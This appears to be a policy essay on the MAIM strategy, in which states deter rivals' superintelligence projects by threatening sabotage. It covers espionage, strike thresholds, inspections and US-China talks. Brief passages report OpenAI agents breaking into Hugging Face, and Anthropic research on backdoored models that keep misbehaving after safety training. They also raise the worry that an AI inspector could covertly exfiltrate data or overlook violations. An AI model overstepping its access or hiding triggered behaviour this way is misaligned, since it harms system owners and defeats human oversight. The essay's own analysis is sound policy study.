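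The speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision in 1962 to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Putting missiles there was a quick way to make up for a weakness that everyone now knew about. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, and Air Force Magazine (2012) stresses his belief that he could bully Kennedy. One of his marshals had assured him that the missiles would pass for palm trees. A U-2 photographed them that October, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, and by 1970 his successors had built more ICBMs than the Americans had.

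Exposure also made an American attack more tempting, as Khrushchev had feared. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen used the new intelligence to outline a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. He thought it had a fair chance of destroying most of them. Other aides were appalled, and Kennedy never adopted the plan. But it would have made little sense a year earlier, when officials believed the Soviets had dozens of ICBMs.

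For several years, secrecy protected a weak Soviet force from attack, but it also led the Americans to build a stronger force of their own. Secrecy would have both effects for China if it hid its AI progress and Washington assumed the worst.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Analysts who had counted Soviet launchers knew most of what they needed to know about the threat. A photograph of a Chinese data centre more closely resembles the evidence American analysts had before the Corona satellites, when they measured the floor space of Soviet factories and assumed the factories ran at full capacity. A lab's chips are only a rough guide to how good its models are, and a better training method can improve those models without 18 months of construction that satellites could photograph.

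Commerce also makes AI easier to judge. Americans can download Kimi K3 and test it, which they could not do with a Soviet ICBM. If Moonshot had exaggerated what K3 could do, outsiders would have found out within days, whereas Khrushchev kept up his missile bluff for years. A Chinese or American lab could still bluff about a model it had not released.

The 1949 test is a less encouraging precedent for detection. An American plane detected fallout that had drifted over the Pacific, but an AI system that learns to design its successor releases nothing into the air. The plane also found the fallout five days after the explosion, whereas MAIM would have required Washington to recognise the danger and disable the Soviet programme before August 1949. American analysts thought they probably had until 1953.

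## Who has more reason to strike first?

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears the rival will reach superintelligence first, or because it expects the rival to attack and wants to strike first. Strategists usually call the first motive prevention and the second pre-emption, though writers on AI use the words loosely. Poor visibility into a rival's AI progress can strengthen both motives.

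### Mutual pre-emption

Arnold describes how one motive could lead to the other. Suppose American analysts see signs that a Chinese lab is close to a breakthrough but can't be sure. Washington can wait for better evidence, or it can attack and accept whatever China does in return. If American leaders believe that a Chinese superintelligence would dominate them permanently, they may see retaliation as the smaller loss.

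Beijing can reason the same way, and each government knows the other can. Each may then conclude that the other will attack if it believes its rival is close to a breakthrough, and so decide that it should attack first. This could happen even if neither country were near one.

The last step in this reasoning is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that destroys its rival's missiles on the ground removes the weapons that threatened it, but a rival whose data centres have been disabled can still use missiles and hackers against the attacker's data centres. To protect its AI project, the attacker would have to attack the armed forces of a nuclear power. The exception is a rival whose hackers depend on AI that runs in the disabled data centres. That is less far-fetched than when Arnold was writing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

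Players in war games act on such fears. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which teams play governments such as the United States and China. Teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in exercises at RAND, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Because players lose nothing when they order a missile strike, the games are a poor guide to how often real governments would order one, though they are a better guide to the beliefs that make people consider it.

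The game-theoretic results are even gloomier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. The two economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose it. The rivalry becomes even less stable when Root adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. Adding dangers that grow over time and threaten everyone, such as misaligned AI, may make cooperation possible.

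Better intelligence would not prevent sabotage in Root's simplest game, because each country would sabotage the other even if it could see everything the other was doing. Seeing a rival's progress matters only if a government would rather leave a harmless rival alone. Attacking a nuclear power is dangerous enough that governments probably would, at least when the attack would be violent and easy to trace.

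### Strikes on poor intelligence

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned about mistaken strikes in an early response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what it saw, because nobody could be sure when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

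Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this warning as they do to Arnold, by blaming the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They even write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that under MAIM, states would start with mild sabotage and explain what would provoke something worse, so an early cyberattack could serve as a warning.

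Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even without MAIM. But some of their advice would also make attacks easier to justify or more likely to work. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage in the name of self-preservation. Both changes would give a government less reason to hold back, even when its decision to attack is a mistake. Verification would make such mistakes rarer, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what each nation can do alone and to develop into a system of verification later. Mistaken attacks could therefore be most common in the early period, when attackers would face the fewest consequences.

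Political scientists studied a version of this problem before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) ask when a shift in power leads to preventive war. They argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. Many scholars had thought that one country's economy rapidly outgrowing another's was enough to cause such a war. If a rival can see the government's choice perfectly, the threat of attack persuades the government not to invest, and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

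A country that gives up its weapons but can't prove it may still be attacked, as Iraq was in 2003. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded four months later, so Iraq got little benefit from having disarmed. Secrecy was not the whole cause, since American officials had other reasons to want Saddam Hussein gone and inspectors were in the country at the time.

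A hidden Chinese project to build superintelligence would fit Debs and Monteiro's theory well. American AI fits it less well, because much of the progress comes from companies competing for customers. Even if Beijing could see all of that progress, it might still fail to deter it unless Washington was able and willing to hold those companies back.

### A worked example

A calculation can show how each country's decisions might change if one can see the other's AI progress more clearly. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how well either government can detect a breakthrough. The example assumes the usual view that the United States is open and China is closed.

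Each government initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that its rival is near a breakthrough. Chinese intelligence gives a warning 90 per cent of the time when the United States is near one, and a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. American intelligence gives a warning only 60 per cent of the time when China is near one, and a false alarm 30 per cent of the time when it isn't.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is correct. It divides the chance of a correct warning by the chance of any warning:

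China: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

United States: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

If no warning comes, China's estimate falls to 1.2 per cent (0.01 / 0.82) and America's to 6 per cent (0.04 / 0.67). A warning therefore changes China's estimate a great deal and America's much less.

Whether 18 or 50 per cent is enough to justify an attack depends on what the attack would cost and achieve. The strike threshold is the probability of a rival's breakthrough above which striking looks better than waiting:

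strike threshold = cost of the strike / (chance of success × loss averted)

A strike exposes the attacker to harms including retaliation and the danger of a wider war, whether or not the rival was really close to superintelligence. A successful strike on a rival that was close averts the loss the attacker would suffer if the rival got there first. Suppose that loss is 100 units and a strike has an even chance of success. If the expected harm from striking is 15 units, a strike is worthwhile only when the chance that the rival is close exceeds 15 / (0.5 × 100), or 30 per cent. That threshold falls to 15 per cent if the expected harm is 7.5 units, and to 5 per cent if it is 2.5 units.

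| Strike threshold | When China strikes | Chinese strikes that are mistaken | When the United States strikes | American strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | After a warning | 50% | Never | None |
| 15% | After a warning | 50% | After a warning | 82% |
| 5% | After a warning | 50% | With or without a warning | 90% |

When a strike would have serious consequences for the attacker, the threshold for striking is high and only the country with better intelligence attacks. At a threshold of 30 per cent, that country is China, because its warnings are reliable enough to act on and America's aren't. When the consequences are less serious, the United States attacks more often than China and makes more mistakes. If the same situation arose 1,000 times at a threshold of 15 per cent, China would strike 180 times and be wrong 90 times, while the United States would strike 330 times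 and be wrong 270 times. At 5 per cent, the United States strikes every time, so its intelligence no longer affects its decision.

A government will have different thresholds for different kinds of attack. A missile strike on a nuclear power might bring losses greater than any possible gain, which would put the threshold above 100 per cent, so no evidence would justify it. A government might lose very little by launching a cyberattack that the victim can't trace. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller points out that a government with little to lose from an attack has little reason to hold back, even when the attack will almost certainly fail. American and Chinese hackers might therefore tamper with the other country's training runs on evidence far too weak to justify an air raid.

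### What does restraint buy?

For deterrence to work, a country that holds back must be safer than one that doesn't. Suppose the United States could either continue towards a breakthrough or stop short. If it continues, China will get a warning 90 per cent of the time and strike. If it stops, China will strike only after a false alarm, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Stopping therefore cuts America's risk of being struck by 80 percentage points. China would reduce its own risk much less by stopping.

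| Strike threshold | Risk to the United States: continues / holds back | Risk to China: continues / holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| 15% | 90% / 10% | 60% / 30% |
| 5% | 90% / 10% | 100% / 100% |

Chinese restraint cuts the risk by 30 percentage points at 15 per cent. It has no effect at 30 per cent, because the United States would not have attacked even without it, or at 5 per cent, because the United States attacks anyway.

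The same pattern holds between these thresholds. American restraint is worth 80 points at any threshold from just above 1.2 per cent to just below 50 per cent, but Chinese restraint is worth something only between about 6 and 18 per cent. A warning affects an American decision only when the threshold lies between what Washington believes without a warning and what it believes after one, and poor intelligence keeps those two beliefs close together.

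In this example, secrecy protects China if a strike would have serious consequences for the United States, which never has enough evidence to act. If the consequences would be minor, secrecy exposes China to attack whether or not it is near a breakthrough. Either way, avoiding a strike gives China little reason to stop short of one. Soviet secrecy about missiles had similarly mixed effects.

The example is too harsh on China in one respect, because it keeps the American starting estimate at 10 per cent whatever China does. If China held back for years, Americans might lower their estimate, which would make them less likely to strike at any given threshold. But they would have to learn of China's restraint from the same poor intelligence.

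Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, had a different doubt about restraint. A country that stops its own AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can tie their threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so encourage a rival to use safer ones. The rival would then give up much less by showing restraint, but its restraint would also be harder to observe, since a recursion can look much like supervised research.

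### When the attacker expects to be attacked

Arnold's argument about pre-emption requires one more number, r, the probability that the rival will attack anyway. Suppose, for simplicity, that a strike by either country would start the same costly war. A government that does nothing then still faces that war with probability r, so a strike of its own adds only the remaining cost:

new threshold = (1 − r) × old threshold

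With a starting threshold of 30 per cent, the United States never strikes. If Washington doesn't know how close American labs are, it will expect a Chinese strike about 18 per cent of the time, which is how often China gets a warning of any kind. That expectation lowers the American threshold to about 25 per cent. Washington still doesn't attack, because its estimate after a warning is only 18 per cent.

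If Washington knows that an American lab is near a breakthrough, however, it will expect a 90 per cent chance that China will strike. Its own threshold for striking will then fall to 3 per cent, so it would attack China even without a warning.

A leading country that is easy to observe could therefore become more aggressive just when it has something to hide. American restraint would remove most of this pressure, since the expected risk of a Chinese strike would fall to 10 per cent and the American threshold would rise back to 27 per cent. Washington also may not know how close American companies are. For the reason given earlier, attacking Chinese data centres would do little to protect American ones, so the United States would only ensure that China lost its AI project in the same war.

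### America's lead

The example gives both countries the same starting estimate, although the United States is ahead. Suppose instead that China puts the chance of an American breakthrough at 20 per cent, and the United States puts the chance of a Chinese one at 5 per cent. After a warning, China's estimate rises to 69 per cent and America's to just under 10 per cent. At a threshold of 15 per cent, only China would now strike. At a threshold of 5 per cent, the United States would no longer strike without a warning, but it would still strike after one.

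A lead makes the United States less likely to attack and more likely to be attacked. This would change if Americans came to believe they had lost the lead, as some briefly did after DeepSeek released R1. In the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that even a country that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage.

Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to strike. Its leaders may be content to let the Americans get to AGI first because they expect to obtain the technology by espionage and then put it to better use. They may also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Either belief would make an American breakthrough seem less harmful to China and raise its threshold for striking.

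Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks the loss would be limited for any country with well-prepared nuclear forces. He argues that AGI could not reliably destroy such forces or stop their missiles, partly because nobody could test the attack under real conditions. If he is right, neither country has good reason to risk a preventive war. But Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about AGI, so a president who did not share Fearon's view could still order a strike.

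The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because it would give governments a shared idea of what to expect. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed, since the same publishing delays would hide more progress in a faster race.

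### Fear of retaliation

How much a strike would harm the attacker depends mostly on how the victim responds. Since even a cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than strike.

The two countries also have different weapons for such a strike. Delaney notes that China apparently can't fire its longest-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that would show Americans that the warheads were conventional. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States has long-range bombers that can carry conventional bombs, and it used them against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

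Cyberattacks and sabotage by hired criminals would be the more realistic options for both countries. Delaney expects China to start with these, which would leave time for negotiation before anyone fired a missile. Deniability makes an attack less risky for the attacker, but it can also bring retaliation on a country that did nothing. If a training run failed during a crisis, American officials might blame China for an ordinary fault.

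A war that began over something else would make AI sites much more likely targets. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, Delaney writes, attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Each side would already be suffering most of the harm a war would bring, and hitting a data centre would add little to it. A government that would never start a war over AI might therefore still destroy its rival's AI projects once a war was under way.

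### Would a strike work?

If a strike's chance of success falls by half, the strike threshold doubles. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals see little point in trying.

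But an attacker may not need to destroy everything. The largest training runs use a few very large sites, and a delay of some months could be enough for a rival only that far behind. Delaney also suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to trust the model with anything important. Such a bluff would take almost no effort, and the company would struggle to disprove it.

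Mazarr's broader objection is that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, none of which would justify a war. He also sees little sign that either government is now thinking about preventive attacks. American leaders assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in autumn 2026 doesn't refute his argument, since it isn't a sudden leap, but it leaves governments less time to interpret each step before the next.

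### Delaney's odds

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work in practice. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
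| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

He therefore sees about a one-in-four chance that threats and attacks will slow AI development as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. His second estimate is as high as 60 per cent because he finds the strategic case for attacking strong, but no higher because he thinks governments would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start attacking.

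Delaney's figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks and causes at least six months' delay (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 per cent chance that it does both and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Washington might then move its AI work to protected sites, retaliate, or do both. On these estimates, an effective attack has a 40 per cent chance of leading to continued confrontation rather than American concessions.

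These are one researcher's judgments, and the steps are less separate than the multiplication suggests. Delaney acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. His definition of the second step also excludes the case in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race, even though MAIM would then have succeeded without an attack.

Delaney says that similar reasoning could apply with the countries' roles reversed, but he gives no separate odds for an American attack on China. American officials would probably be less likely today to believe that China was about to overtake them, because they think they are ahead. If they did come to believe it, they would also have to decide which Chinese lab to attack, and their best evidence might be a large order of chips and a few researchers who had stopped publishing.

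## Would deterrence be steadier if American labs closed up or China opened up?

If poor intelligence makes governments more likely to attack by mistake, the United States might be safer with labs that Chinese spies can get into. Delaney lists options for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and one is not to pursue level 5, the highest on RAND's security scale. He doesn't recommend this himself. His separate list for people who would rather the United States raced begins with protecting data centres in advance.

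### Why leave a lab open to spies?

Chinese officials who could read a lab's messages would have less need to assume the worst about its next model. Weak security would also make a cyberattack more likely to work, which Delaney thinks would make a missile strike less likely. He also suggests building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people and so be less likely to start a wider conflict.

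A country that can copy its rival's best model also has less reason to destroy that model. Delaney writes that if China could still steal weights well into an intelligence recursion, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly doubt that a country could dominate a close rival just by reaching some level of AI first. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and theft and distillation make such a lead hard to keep.

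Stealing models would help China least during a fast recursion, which is also when China would have the most to fear. Suppose an American lab is doing research at ten times the normal pace. A copy of its model that is three months old would be two and a half years behind at today's pace, so Chinese hackers would have to steal new versions repeatedly. China would also need enough chips to run them. If it could run only a tenth as many copies as the American lab, it would have a tenth as many automated researchers. Delaney accepts that a shortage of compute might keep China behind even with the same models.

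Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that under a system of mutual threats, labs would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists but not enough to keep out governments, which have to be able to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international halt to frontier AI, but they also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

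The Cold War provides a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each could then rely on its ability to retaliate, and had less reason to fire first in a crisis. But leaving labs open to spies, unlike leaving cities undefended, also lets the rival steal technology. The treaty also bound both countries. If American labs stayed open to spies while Chinese labs improved their security, only the Americans would be vulnerable.

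### What would weak security cost?

A lab that Chinese hackers can get into is open to other intruders too. The security that Barnett and Scher describe corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Russian and North Korean hackers could probably also get past it, and North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to pay for weapons, would have a use for a model that hacks well. Criminals are also catching up with governments, because they can download open models that hack about as well as the best American ones did some months earlier. Even if a lab can keep criminals out now, it might not be able to next year.

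Hackers who can read a lab's files can often change them too. An American lab that knew Chinese hackers were in its systems could not be sure they were only reading files, and would have to distrust its own training data.

Weak security might speed up the race by giving the laggard the leader's advances. Both countries would then approach a recursion at about the same time, and each would feel it had less time to test its models. But theft also makes winning less valuable, because the winner can't keep its lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) stress this point in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a crash American project might end up helping America's rivals, as the Manhattan Project helped Moscow. So far there is little sign that theft discourages anyone from racing. Distillation has helped Chinese companies keep up, but no American lab is known to have slowed down because of it.

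It is also unclear who would carry out a policy of weak security. The labs are private companies with trade secrets to protect, and some, including Google DeepMind, aim for tighter security once their models can automate AI research. If they succeed, Beijing will lose much of its view of their progress just as they approach MAIM's red line.

### The espionage dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies could get into an American project to build superintelligence, rivals would keep pace, and if they couldn't, rivals might attack. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three reasons rivals might not attack. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might mislead them about its progress, but its electricity use, construction and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might hold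 off because they expected to win, but that would require a race too close for anyone to take care.

Very tight security would bring further problems. Katzke and Futerman expect intense surveillance to put off talented researchers. They add that a project concentrated in one protected place would be easier to destroy in a single attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look more closely at a project that spies and hackers can't get into. Its owners could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance to keep saboteurs out. Rivals could then threaten it only with missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. To keep its threats credible, the government might fire missiles at the site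 and risk a nuclear war.

Attackers would probably still have some milder options. Even a well-protected lab needs electricity, cooling equipment and new chips, and saboteurs could target these without entering its network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves note that few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars involving countries skilled at hacking. If cyberattacks are that weak, tight security would remove only a weak threat.

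The dilemma also depends on equating knowledge of a lab's progress with possession of its technology. A lab could guard its weights and methods closely and still publish how much of its research is done by AI systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Beijing would then find it harder to steal the technology but easier to follow the lab's progress, provided it believed the published figures.

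### Hardening and hiding

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects against attack, threaten massive retaliation in advance, and deliberately make it hard for China to tell how advanced the projects were or where to hit them. They call this risky, but point out that it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. They don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

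Hendrycks and Khoja object that an opaque, heavily protected race would invite panic. They argue that if a country hardens its projects, refuses to negotiate or allow inspection, and carries on after its rivals have taken milder action against it, those rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justify stronger action. They also expect hardening to be slow and expensive, leaving the country less to spend on research.

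But labs can have innocent reasons for tightening security. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American labs have had good reason to build stronger barriers around their agents, and some of those barriers would also keep spies out. Officials in Beijing might struggle to distinguish this from preparations for a secret bid for dominance. The objection is more convincing against concealment, which is harder to explain as a safety measure.

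Hardening American labs raises China's threshold for striking because a strike is less likely to succeed, while concealment worsens the evidence China uses to decide whether to strike. In the worked example, an America as hard to read as China would be safer from attacks that risked serious consequences for China, but would suffer more mistaken attacks that China could deny at little risk.

The most dangerous time might come before American labs finished tightening their security. If Chinese leaders expected that within a year they could no longer watch or disable American projects, they would have a reason to act before then.

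### The price of being seen

China's AI work could instead become easier to see. China would then be safer if it held back from racing, because American analysts would be less likely to mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough. But if it raced, it would lose the uncertainty that now discourages an American attack. Chinese leaders would probably want something in return, most obviously a better view of American labs.

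The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain in 2020 why countries so rarely make such bargains. Monitoring an agreement to limit weapons must reveal enough to show that each country is keeping its word, but revealing much more may endanger the country under inspection. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Katzke and Futerman, who apply it to superintelligence, explain that a country may prefer to pay for an arms race if any inspections good enough to catch cheating would also expose its weaknesses.

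Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and Iraqi officials complained that some of the inspectors were spies. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some buildings belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

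Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked which technologies make the trade-off hardest. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If a country uses the technology throughout its economy and armed forces, inspectors who look closely will see other secrets too. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both problems, but they expect a superintelligence project to have neither. It would need the largest data centres, and nobody would yet depend on what it was building. They suggest keeping its computers apart from those that run AI for the military, so that inspectors could visit one site without learning about the other.

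That argument was stronger when it was made in December 2024. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic also makes its money by selling Claude, so an inspector looking for an intelligence recursion there would have to examine the company's ordinary business.

### How much trust is enough?

Imperfect inspection can still be useful. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with a set of payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but with their numbers, a country would need to trust the other much more before holding back.

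| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

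10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers make holding back worth 3p to a country and racing worth 3p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that the other country holds back. Racing is therefore better unless the country is certain that the other will hold back. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, and they expect cooperation to bring extra benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would match racing at only 50 per cent confidence that the other country will do the same.

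How much inspection the two countries need therefore depends on how dangerous each thinks a race would be. If both expected a disaster, rough checks could be enough. If either thought winning would be nearly as good as peace, it would want far stronger proof before it held back.

### Inspecting data centres

The easiest agreement would be a promise not to hide large sites. In the 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to deliberately conceal things from each other's monitoring satellites. Barnett and Scher suggest a similar ban on putting AI data centres in bunkers or submarines, and starting early to track where AI chips are. Keeping data centres visible from space would expose little that satellites can't already photograph, but the other side wouldn't learn much about the work inside.

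Inspectors could learn more by checking the chips. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The lab would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so that the weights stayed private. Such checks could confirm that a lab had trained the model it declared, but not whether people or AI systems had done the research behind it, which is what MAIM's red line depends on.

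American companies would worry about what inspectors might notice. Harris and Harris described a component whose loss would have shut a data centre for months, and an inspector might well walk past a similar one. Many sites also hold other customers' data.

Inspections could expose chips that Chinese companies weren't supposed to have, and American officials might be able to use the serial numbers to trace the smugglers. Beijing might therefore admit inspectors only if Washington promised not to use their findings to enforce its export controls. The United States would then be giving up evidence it badly wants, and many members of Congress would probably object.

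### Using AI as the inspector

Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspection only in passing, but it is an obvious way to ease the trade-off. An AI system could read a lab's code and records on site and report only whether the lab had broken the agreement. Its operators could then erase its memory, as Barnett and Scher suggest for AI systems that watch for other dangerous activities. American, Russian and international experts tried something similar with nuclear weapons between 1996 and 2002. They built a detector that measured the plutonium in a closed container and showed only a green or red light. The governments never put it into regular use.

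Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. Engineers can take a radiation detector apart to see how it works, but they can't yet check an AI model that way, even with its weights. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that models they had trained to misbehave at a certain signal still did so after standard safety training. A Chinese lab would worry that an American model might secretly send out the lab's methods. The Americans would worry that a Chinese model had been trained to overlook a violation, or that the lab would give any inspector false records.

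### Evaluators who stay

Human evaluators inside a lab would have a better chance of recognising a recursion. METR has already spent time inside Anthropic, which plans to make such arrangements permanent. The evaluators' reports would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them, so it would probably want Chinese or international staff among the evaluators.

Rivals have let each other's inspectors watch secret factories before. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what came through the gates but did not enter the workshops. An evaluator looking for a recursion at an AI lab would have to go inside, because the lab might release nothing while the recursion was under way.

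American companies would therefore have to show a rival's representatives their most closely guarded research methods. Anthropic would not even let METR publish much of this information. Evaluators could publish only a conclusion, such as how much of a lab's research still involved people, but they would have to see the methods to reach it. Unless Congress passed a law requiring labs to admit foreign evaluators, the government would probably have to persuade each lab separately.

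Beijing could order its labs to take part. But it would have to exempt the evaluators from its secrecy and anti-espionage laws, and let Chinese researchers speak freely to them. Instead, it is restricting researchers' travel, partly to keep what they know in the country.

### Can threats obtain inspections?

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of a strike as a way to make rivals accept inspections, so that governments don't have to rely on spies alone. MIRI objects that this is circular. If a government needs inspections to tell when its rival has crossed a red line, its threat is empty without them and gives the rival no reason to accept them.

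The only solution MIRI sees is for the government to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. MIRI knows of no precedent for this and expects countries to resist such blackmail. Even if a country gave in, the government making the threat would need to examine very carefully whatever it was shown.

MIRI's objection has less force against a threat to act if inspections are refused, because Washington would not need to detect a recursion first. The United States can already see many Chinese data centres by satellite, and it would know at once if Beijing refused to let inspectors into one of them. But the threat would work only for sites that Washington knew about, and a country that refuses inspections may have little left to hide, as was the case with Iraq.

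Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to come more gradually. They argue that governments won't rush into verification without a strong reason, and that a standing threat of sabotage would provide one. Partial information from spies could support the first threats, which need not be precise. This partly answers the circularity objection, but the approach works less well for Washington than for Beijing, because American labs are easier to spy on.

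MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher add that countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, so that a secret project would take longer to succeed and inspectors would have more time to find it. Countries might also need to delete powerful models that could restart the research quickly. Barnett and Scher think this would be difficult to verify, since even a very large model fits on a few disks.

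### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not agreed on inspections. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place during trade talks in the United States in September. After a summit between Trump and Xi ended in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents.

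*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American version calls the subject "super intelligence" instead of AI and puts the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so its use here doesn't mean that the two governments were discussing the far more powerful AI that MAIM concerns.

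Neither Trump nor Xi announced limits on AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control.

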